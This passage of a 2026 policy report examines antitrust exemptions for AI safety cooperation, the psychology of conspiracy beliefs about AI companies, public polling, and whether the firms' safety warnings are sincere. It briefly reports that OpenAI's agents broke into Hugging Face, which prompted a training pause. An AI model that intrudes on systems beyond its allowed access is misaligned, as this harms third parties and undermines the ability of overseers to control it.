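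It is hard to tell how much safety work antitrust law prevents, since most of the evidence comes from the companies and people who want the exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit such work on unreleased models, but a company also has a commercial reason not to show a competitor its next product. Just Security's article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic met regularly about a standards body from July onwards without an exemption.

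The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), which concern cooperation in every industry, argue that enforcers rarely challenge useful projects because doing so would be foolish. The institute worries more about enforcers being too lenient with projects that serve as cover for price-fixing. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), sees AI companies' request for an exemption as part of a wider effort to escape ordinary law. Even the Trump administration, which generally opposes strict AI rules, called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

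In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They still propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. "Ruse" is a claim about motive, and the companies could want both safer AI and less competition. Whatever their motives, the Banks-Schiff bill would leave them a lot of discretion.

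Companies that agreed to a delay would only have to notify the Justice Department, not wait for its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The department would have to keep the notices from the public, so a startup harmed by an agreement might never find out about it. The bill says that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it doesn't say the same about agreements to delay or limit AI. It also doesn't say that companies may limit only their own models. Two large developers might therefore claim protection for an agreement to stop supplying a smaller competitor that they considered unsafe. They would have to prove their purpose only if someone took them to court, and a competitor that couldn't afford to sue would have to rely on the Justice Department to do so.

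Congress could fix much of this by extending the ban on boycotts to every agreement, setting an expiry date for delays, and publishing the notices once they no longer need to be secret. Felstead suggests a law requiring developers to stop work on a model once it reaches a specified level of danger. This would be a cleaner solution, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring and so wouldn't need an exemption, but Congress is unlikely to adopt it soon.

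## Why concentrated power attracts conspiracy theories

If competing AI companies agreed out of public view to delay a product, as the Banks-Schiff bill would allow, most people who heard about the deal would probably distrust it. Some would decide that the companies had plotted it in advance. Psychologists have studied belief in such plots mainly through theories about vaccines, climate change and assassinations. They know a fair amount about who holds these beliefs, but much less about what causes them.

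### From distrust to a plot

*The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) reviews the research and sorts the reasons for belief into three motives. People want to understand what is going on (the epistemic motive), to feel safe and in control (existential), and to think well of themselves and their group (social). A conspiracy theory seems to help with all three, because it explains a confusing event, identifies who is dangerous, and blames somebody else for a bad outcome. Many of the links reported in the review are only correlations.

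Someone can distrust Google, thinking it wants lenient safety tests because they are cheaper, without believing in a conspiracy. A conspiracy theory adds the belief that several people coordinated in secret and meant harm. Five features of a situation seem to make this easier to believe, and frontier AI has all of them.

A conspiracy theory is easier to believe when the suspects look like one powerful group. *The Big Pharma conspiracy* (2013) describes how believers use "Big Pharma" to mean drug companies, regulators, politicians and often doctors, although their interests conflict. "The AI companies" can become the same sort of label, even though Anthropic and OpenAI's president have been funding opposite sides of election campaigns. A joint standards body makes this mistake easier, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic really are acting together on standards.

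According to Douglas and colleagues, belief in conspiracies also appears stronger when an event is very large or significant and an ordinary explanation seems inadequate. People who have heard AI executives say their products could cause a catastrophe may find it hard to accept that a safety rule has an odd loophole because a committee ran out of time.

When decisions are made in private, people have to guess about them. People with a stronger need for a definite answer, which psychologists call the need for cognitive closure, are more likely to accept a prominent conspiracy theory about an event that has no clear official explanation. The planned Standards Authority is known mainly through unnamed sources, so people have to guess at much of it.

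Someone who sees that the largest developers profit from a strict rule may take that profit as a motive and infer that they designed the rule for that purpose. This inference is weak because a company can profit even from a rule it opposed. Douglas and colleagues don't discuss this step directly, so their review supports it less than the others.

People who feel they have no influence over politics are also more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and the losers of a political contest seem to believe them more than the winners do. Hardly anyone outside a few AI companies has any say in how those companies test their models.

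Benjamin Dow, a management professor who studies belief in conspiracy theories, thinks AI triggers all three motives in the 2017 review. His November 2026 article in The Skeptic, *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*, gives an example of how distrust turns into belief in a plot. It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies withhold information, but much more of a leap to claim that they are building AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will depend on a basic income. People who believe this treat a legitimate worry about jobs as evidence of a plan.

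### Power as a reason to disbelieve

Some people tend to suspect a hidden group, whatever the subject. Psychologists call this tendency conspiracy mentality and measure it by asking people how much they agree with general statements, such as the claim that politicians are puppets of powers behind the scenes.

Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein studied how people with a conspiracy mentality decide whom to believe. They surveyed 275 people and then ran three experiments, with 195, 464 and 225 participants, in the United States and Germany. The participants judged sources with varying authority on the history of the two world wars. *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias* (Dolan, 2018) reports that people low in conspiracy mentality found a professional historian much more credible than an amateur, while people high in it found the two about equally credible. The researchers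 had expected the second group to prefer the amateur, but Imhoff told Dolan that this group seemed to ignore who the source was.

The experimenters controlled which sources people saw, so they could test whether a source's status affected its credibility. But they could not assign people a conspiracy mentality, and those who score high on it may also differ in other ways. Imhoff said the studies don't show what causes what.

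Lamberty and Imhoff found a stronger reaction in medicine. For *Powerful Pharma and Its Marginalized Alternatives?* they surveyed two groups, of 392 and 204 people, and found that those higher in conspiracy mentality preferred alternative treatments. They then asked 185 people to judge a made-up herbal drug. People with a strong conspiracy mentality rated the drug as better and more effective when it was attributed to a group of patients than when it was attributed to a pharmaceutical consortium, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Distrust of power influences choice of medical procedures*. In another experiment, with 239 people, they again found that power and conspiracy mentality together affected how people rated a drug.

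In the history studies, these people trusted an authoritative source no more than other sources, while in the drug study they trusted a powerful source less. Perhaps they thought a drug company had more to gain from lying than a historian did. The basic pattern has appeared in several studies on two subjects, but Imhoff and Lamberty worked on all of them, so it would be more convincing if an independent team found it too.

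If the pattern also holds for AI, a safety certificate backed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might reassure most people but not those high in conspiracy mentality, and it might even make them more wary. They might also trust a small developer's model too readily just because the developer is small, even though a small company also has products to sell and its model could be just as dangerous.

### Does losing control make people see plots?

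A popular explanation for conspiracy belief is that people who lose control of their lives compensate by deciding that somebody else is in charge. Having an enemy may be less frightening than having no explanation. In a typical experiment, participants write about a time when they had no control, a time when they did, or something neutral, and then rate some conspiracy theories. Douglas and colleagues cited experiments in which people who felt out of control believed conspiracy theories more.

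Later research gave much less support to the idea that lacking control leads people to believe conspiracy theories. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis, including unpublished ones, which matters because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. The overall effect was d = -0.05 and was not statistically significant. Here, d is the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people's answers vary. With a gap of 0.05, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group only about 51 times in 100.

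The result didn't depend on how the experimenters had threatened people's sense of control, or on the comparison group. But the predicted effect appeared more often when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories instead of general claims. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reports six online studies that the same two researchers ran with a colleague, in which threats to control had no effect.

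One possible problem is that writing about a bad memory for a few minutes is nothing like losing your home, so Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022) studied people who had really lost control of something. In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, they found that people on the losing side of a referendum came to believe more in conspiracies. Tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather, and changes in people's sense of control predicted changes in that belief.

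These results are closer to real life, but they are weaker evidence of cause. People who lose a referendum also have to live under a decision they dislike, made by people they may already distrust. It is therefore too early to conclude that people believe in AI plots because AI makes them feel powerless. Powerlessness and conspiracy belief often occur together, but the experiments mostly fail to show that one causes the other.

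Other feelings are more closely tied to conspiracy belief. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, summarised a meta-analysis of many possible risk factors. CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates* reports that a sense of being discriminated against had the strongest link with conspiracy belief. Anomie, the feeling that society's shared rules and bonds have broken down, had a moderate link, and the need for control had only a small one. These are correlations too, but people may react more to unfair treatment than to a lack of control. The parallel with AI is loose, since being left off a standards committee is much milder than discrimination.

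### Corruption and inequality

People may also suspect plots because real plots are common where they live. Alper (2023), in *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries*, tested this with four datasets, one covering 20,207 people in 21 countries and the others covering 4,935, 24,424 and 5,973 people in 24 or 25 countries each. In all four, conspiracy belief was higher in more corrupt countries, and the link remained after Alper adjusted for other differences between countries.

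Alper also found that less educated people were more prone to conspiracy beliefs, but only in countries with little corruption. That would make sense if educated people in very corrupt countries have good reason to be suspicious. But this pattern appeared in only two of the four datasets, so it may not be real.

The abstract's claim that corruption "breeds" conspiracy beliefs is stronger than the evidence allows. Researchers can adjust only for measured differences. The influence could also run the other way, if people who assume that everyone is crooked are quicker to pay bribes. Still, the basic correlation has now appeared four times in large samples, which is stronger support than most findings in this field have.

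Belief in conspiracy theories is also linked to economic conditions. *Multinational data show that conspiracy beliefs are associated* (2023) reports a survey of 6,723 people in 36 countries. People who were gloomier about their country's economy were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and belief tended to be lower in richer countries. The researchers suggest that distrust might have a rational basis in hard times.

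*Economic inequality and conspiracy theories* (Salvador Casara, 2022) argues that inequality leads people to believe conspiracy theories by creating anomie. When the gap between rich and poor grows, people feel that society is breaking down and look for whoever is responsible.

Some experimental evidence suggests that inequality increases belief in conspiracy theories. *How does economic inequality shape conspiracy theories?* describes a survey of 300 Chinese residents and three experiments. In one experiment, 160 people read about a virtual society with either high or low inequality. In the other two, with 191 and 210 people, the researchers varied how unequal China itself seemed. When inequality seemed greater, participants judged the rich to be less moral and believed more strongly in conspiracies by them. In the last experiment, inequality also predicted belief in conspiracies by poor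 people, which the researchers linked to anomie. Inequality may therefore make people more suspicious of everyone, not only the rich.

These experiments come closest to the situation in AI because the researchers varied how concentrated an advantage seemed to be and then measured suspicion. But being rich is different from writing the rules, and none of these studies tested whether leaving AI standards to a few companies makes people more likely to believe in a plot. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show all participants the same safety standard, tell half that three developers wrote it and the other half that a broad committee did, and then ask what they thought had happened behind the scenes.

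### The tobacco precedent

Some suspicion of companies is reasonable regardless of a person's psychology, because companies have conspired before. The American cigarette industry is probably the best example. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that corporate and political elites have repeatedly conspired against the public, and that conspiracy theories have helped to expose them.

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of most of the big cigarette companies met at a New York hotel to plan a joint response. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health ahead of every other business consideration and to pay for research through a new industry committee. The committee funded real scientists, but much of the work avoided the question of whether cigarettes were killing people. Meanwhile, the companies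 spent decades telling the public that nobody had proved they were.

Tobacco companies knew more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't. Leaks and lawsuits then made millions of pages of internal documents public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

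In 1960, many people would have thought someone a crank for saying, correctly, that the cigarette companies were secretly working together to hide the dangers of smoking.

The cigarette makers also set up and funded a joint body, and promised that its work would serve the public. It is therefore fair to ask Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how their standards body would be different, and to expect more than a promise in reply. One important difference is that the cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly said that theirs could be. Critics may reply that frightening people helps these companies get the rules they want. That is possible, but it is a separate accusation and needs its own evidence.

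People can use the tobacco case to judge how much checking to demand before they trust an industry's research, but not to determine whether an AI company has hidden a particular test result.

Americans don't yet see the AI and tobacco industries the same way. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 75% said tobacco companies do more harm than good, and 37% said the same of AI companies. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), a survey of 1,116 adult citizens in March, found that 59% wanted AI to be "much more regulated", against 35% for tobacco. Tobacco already has plenty of rules, which must explain part of that gap.

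### What Americans tell pollsters

Few Americans have much confidence in American companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, while 59% had not too much or none, the same share as in August 2024.

The government did worse. In a Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the two questions were about different jobs, but a public regulator would clearly not start with the public's trust.

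Verasight asked more directly about motives. On 18 and 19 June 2026 it told 1,690 adults that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry, and asked what the proposals were mainly for. Of those surveyed, 43% said they were designed to benefit the companies, 9% said to protect the public, 15% said both equally, and 33% weren't sure. The option about benefiting the companies included how they would benefit, by favouring established players and blocking competition, so it may have given some people an argument they hadn't thought of.

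None of these questions were about belief in a secret plan, so the polls measure distrust, and that 43% should not be counted as conspiracy theorists.

Answers about who should be in charge depend heavily on the wording. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, conducted by the polling company YouGov from 1 November to 11 December 2025. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, but the results hardly make it look good. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll that Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates to September 2025. Fox News asked voters a similar question in December 2025.

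| Survey | Question, in short | AI companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | 15% | 20% federal, 19% state and local |
| Verasight | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 15% | 49% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should create the rules? | 53% companies together, 16% each company for itself | 54% |
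| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | 28% | 26% states, 24% Congress, 11% the president |

The tech industry was the most popular single answer in the Fox News poll, but only because the poll split the government into three parts, which together got 61%. The Gallup result is more awkward for critics of the industry, because just over half of Americans thought companies should work together on shared rules, which is roughly what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to do. Gallup's answers add up to more than 100%, so some people must have wanted both industry and government rules. Its respondents also answered about a year before the news about the Standards Authority.

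Support for outside checks is much more consistent. In the Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. Independent experts were the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey, at 43%. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring outside evaluators to review the most powerful systems before companies deploy them.

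A newer poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 2,140 adults which political party would handle AI better. It ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, ending the day before the White House accord. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly.

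Many people haven't made up their minds. Verasight also asked whether people would trust the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. They might listen to a good explanation, but they could hear a conspiracy theory first.

### What conspiracy belief costs

The most serious consequence is that people may ignore a real warning. *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination* proposes that people who see the powerful as a threat to the public come to doubt health authorities and avoid the news sources that represent them. The problem could be worse with AI, because the developer is often the first to learn that its model is dangerous. If Anthropic warned that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a suspicious listener might take the warning for advertising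 or an excuse to burden smaller rivals. The model would be just as dangerous even if the listener were right about the motive.

People don't always dismiss a warning from someone they distrust, though. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many respondents, although a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

Conspiracy theories can also put people off the politics that might restrain the companies. Douglas and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had read about a conspiracy theory were less inclined to vote or take part in party politics, and trusted government institutions less, including ones unrelated to the theory. If conspiracy theories about AI have the same effect, the people most worried about the companies' power could end up doing the least about it. Most participants were students or members of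 survey panels who didn't generally believe in such theories. Douglas and colleagues note that people who already feel shut out of society might react differently, and that a shared theory could even bring them together to act.

Suspicion also makes cooperation on safety harder. From outside, a private meeting about how to stop a model from giving out weapons recipes looks the same as a private meeting to fix prices, and developers can't safely hold the first kind in public. If people treat every private meeting as proof of a plot, executives have a reason to avoid useful meetings or keep no record of them, which would make real misconduct harder to find. Outside inspectors would also have trouble reassuring people who believe in a plot, because those people can decide that anyone who clears a company is working for it.

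Wild accusations also help companies that deserve criticism. McGill Office for Science and Society's *What the “Big Pharma” Accusation Gets Right (and Wrong)* notes that valid criticism of the drug industry often grows into demonization. The industry's defenders can then respond to the demonization and ignore the valid criticism. In AI, someone who worries that a safety certificate could shut out smaller companies can cite some solid antitrust cases. But a spokesperson may find it convenient to group that person with someone who thinks three executives secretly run the government.

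Politicians can use the word "conspiracy" in the same way. Dow notes that Donald Trump, without offering evidence of a plot, described efforts to restrict AI and data centres as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. This casts critics as conspirators, and people who want a data centre further from their homes may be accused of working for Beijing.

*Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* warns against defining conspiracy theories as false, because researchers would first have to establish the truth in each case. Anyone who wants to dismiss an accusation against an AI company also has to establish the truth first.

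## Which accusations against the AI companies hold up

Critics accuse the AI companies of several things, and some of the accusations conflict. For example, some critics say the companies' warnings about AI are advertising, while the investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei were turning the public against AI and making business harder. Some accusations may be true and others false, so each needs its own evidence.

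### What the critics allege

The *advertising* charge rests on the fact that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. A manager who hears that a model might one day outwit humanity may conclude that it can handle routine office work. The charge is hardest to dismiss when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A company may notice that its frightening announcements get more coverage, and so make more such announcements. *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks the industry and the press could be exaggerating how dangerous this year's hacks by AI agents were.

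The *distraction* charge rests on the limited space in newspapers and the limited time of legislators. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who say speculation about future disasters draws attention from present harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from a deadlier problem, the breakdown of the agencies meant to protect the public. The companies would gain from such a distraction, because a rule against a hypothetical catastrophe may cost them little today, while a rule on copyrighted training data could cost them a lot.

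In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that hurt startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The DMV is the office where Americans get driving licences. The charge has some basis in economics, since a large company can profit from a rule that costs its small rivals proportionally more. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to this kind of abuse.

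The *finance* accusation concerns the slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026. Tangermann cites the technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who suggested that a slowdown could help OpenAI "save cash on R&D" and stop smaller American rivals from catching up. A company in an expensive race can't easily stop spending unless its rivals stop too. Anthropic also sold shares to the public two months after Amodei's call, so some people suspect that the warnings were connected to the sale.

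Other accusations target the people who give the warnings or agree with them. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traces more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. If Weiss-Blatt is right, what looks like a broad consensus may be prominent largely because a few rich people fund it.

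Trump went further on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's call, when he denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) describes three posts, in one of which he called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. That is a reasonable question, and one possible answer is the charge of regulatory capture.

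### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the advertising, distraction and capture charges against the companies "clearly false". He argued that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as the people inside them, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make an incredibly dumb plot.

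Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, led the survey. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently take away most of its power over its own future, and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

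That is good evidence that many people outside the companies are worried. It doesn't show that they are as worried as the insiders, because Alexander gives no separate figures for the two groups. Academics may also depend on the companies for computing power and grants, so "unaffiliated" academics aren't always independent.

The results also depend on the wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked about the chance of extinction or disempowerment in several ways. The share who put it above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. On one version, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A journalist could use this series of surveys to report accurately either that about half of researchers see a risk above 10% or that the typical researcher sees a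 5% risk.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the response rate at 15% and suggested that researchers who weren't worried may not have bothered to open the survey. The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team could compare only the groups it could identify, and nobody knows how worried those who didn't respond were.

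Self-selection can greatly skew a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question before the event began and got an average of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. People who attend an event about AI risk presumably already worry about it. The survey of researchers is much better, and Grace, who has led it four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate it because they misunderstand its methods. Still, the "over half" figure is probably uncertain by more than the usual sampling error.

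Many AI researchers seem to consider a catastrophe possible without it being their main worry. In another large survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Most did not name existential risk, and the centre's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that most are not concerned about it. This need not contradict Alexander, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. A researcher may also write "10%" on a form without having thought about extinction before or since.

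Smaller and newer surveys mostly show that experts are concerned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least worried knew the least about safety research. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people read more about it. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

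In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, so people who suspect a network of doomsayers may discount it.

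Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. He is wrong that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until he quit that year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

People who lose money by speaking out are more convincing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions too. Bode points out that Coxon had worked there for only four months. Employees usually earn their shares over several years, so most of that money would have been future pay. Still, few people give up that much future pay to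 help their former employer's marketing.

### What the leaders said before they were rich

Alexander's second reason is stronger, at least for Amodei. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the dangers of superintelligence with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI and told the podcast *80,000 Hours* about wanting to get AI developers to cooperate on safety.

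The 2017 interview counts against the view that the September slowdown call was invented to protect Anthropic's finances, because the basic idea is nine years older than the share sale. Also in 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley as a policy and ethics adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs might avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

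Brockman's reaction, if Hedley remembers it correctly, shows that commercial motives were present at OpenAI from early on. But Brockman, who wanted to win, did not see cooperation on safety as a way to do it, and nine years later he was helping to fund candidates who favour light regulation. If strict rules were an obvious route to profit, one would expect him to support them.

Sam Altman's record is less consistent. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying that people would probably not go extinct and that the future looked wonderful. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. These could be honest changes of mind, since the technology has changed a great deal, but his record might look similar if his statements had followed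 the company's needs.

Early warnings are evidence that a belief is sincere, but they can't show why an executive repeats it today. A founder who has believed something since 2013 may repeat it in 2026 partly because it now helps sales.

### Would the plot pay?

Alexander's third reason, that the plot would be dumb, is the weakest, because companies do dumb things. The steel companies that packed a standards meeting with recruits and directed them by walkie-talkie presumably thought it was a good plan, but they ended up before the Supreme Court.

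The warnings also create problems for the companies, though. Baker worries that fear of AI is feeding opposition to data centres, and the subscribers who sued four developers used the public calls for a slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement. Several of the richest people in the industry have also rejected such warnings. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has gained as much from the AI boom as anyone, dismisses the extinction fears, and Mark Zuckerberg called them "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. They would be unlikely to dismiss these fears if fear helped sell AI chips and chatbots.

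But the warnings could hurt the whole industry while one company benefits from looking responsible. Fear of AI hasn't ruined Anthropic. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that its annualised revenue grew from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August 2026, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. Nobody has shown that the warnings won or lost it any customers. Studying how business buyers respond to them would be more useful than arguing further about Amodei's character.

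The same report weakens the financial accusation against Anthropic, because the company had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have needed a truce to pay its bills. Vaughan-Nichols's point fits OpenAI better, though a need for cash would only show that OpenAI had a motive.

Spending decisions would be better evidence than speeches. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. That must have cost it money, although it had little choice after the break-in. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign in September that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Amodei might answer that stopping alone would only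 give the lead to a less careful company. That position is coherent, but it requires no sacrifice from Anthropic until its rivals agree.

### Does doom crowd out everything else?

Even an honest warning can take attention away from other problems, so Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't refute the distraction charge. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings have this effect in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation.

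An experiment with headlines suggests that people can worry about extinction and other AI issues at once. Congress may find this harder, and the experiment can't measure how a committee spends its year. Critics can point to Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which focuses on catastrophic risks. Such a law would not help someone whom a hiring algorithm had unfairly rejected, though nobody knows whether Congress would otherwise have passed a law about hiring algorithms. No document shows that a company promoted fears of extinction *in order to* distract from other issues.

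### What sincerity leaves open

A sincere person can still write rules that favour their own firm. Suppose an executive believes that only careful companies should train the most powerful models, and that their own company is careful. They will probably think tests based on their company's methods are good tests and see a rival's unfamiliar method as a risk. They could then shut the rival out, believing they were right to. In some ways this is harder to guard against than a deliberate plot, because there would be no documents showing an intent to exclude rivals.

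Buterin describes a version of this problem in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that people who think their AI company is reckless should quit and warn the public. Alexander opposes it. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, to gain time to make it safer before worse companies catch up. Buterin grants that the people behind this plan are trying hard to do the right thing. But he argues that in practice it works out the same as the openly domineering plans of people who simply want to win, because both groups reason that "we are the good guys" and should build it first.

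The law doesn't treat sincerity as a complete defence either. Allied Tube's fears about plastic conduit were partly genuine, and it still lost.

Good intentions can also have bad effects, even when no one is seeking an advantage. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few hands. Whether that is true depends on the rules themselves and who can meet them, not on what Amodei was thinking in 2013.

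### How much a piece of evidence should count

Arguments about motive often go wrong because people collect facts that fit their theory without asking whether the facts fit the opposite theory just as well. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a fact should change someone's mind. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that a company's warnings are a ploy or that they are sincere. After seeing some evidence E, the probability of a ploy is:

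P(ploy given E) = P(E if ploy) × P(ploy) ÷ [P(E if ploy) × P(ploy) + P(E if sincere) × P(sincere)]

Someone might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company's warnings are a ploy, then learn that the company would profit from the rule it wants. They might expect to see that 90% of the time if the warnings were a ploy, and 80% of the time if they were sincere, because a large company profits from many rules. Bayes' rule then puts the chance of a ploy at 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 33%, so the profit barely changes the estimate even though it sounds damning.

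The table applies the same calculation to other evidence, each time starting from 30%. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the warnings are a ploy | Chance if they are sincere | Probability of a ploy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company would profit from the rule | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Its leader gave the same warning before founding it | 10% | 60% | 7% |
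| A leaked memo plans the warnings as a sales campaign | 5% | 0.1% | 96% |
| No such memo has leaked | 95% | 99.9% | 29% |

A memo setting out such a plan would be decisive, because a sincere company would almost never write one. But the lack of a memo proves very little, since most companies with such a plan would keep it from leaking. The cigarette companies' internal papers took decades to come out.

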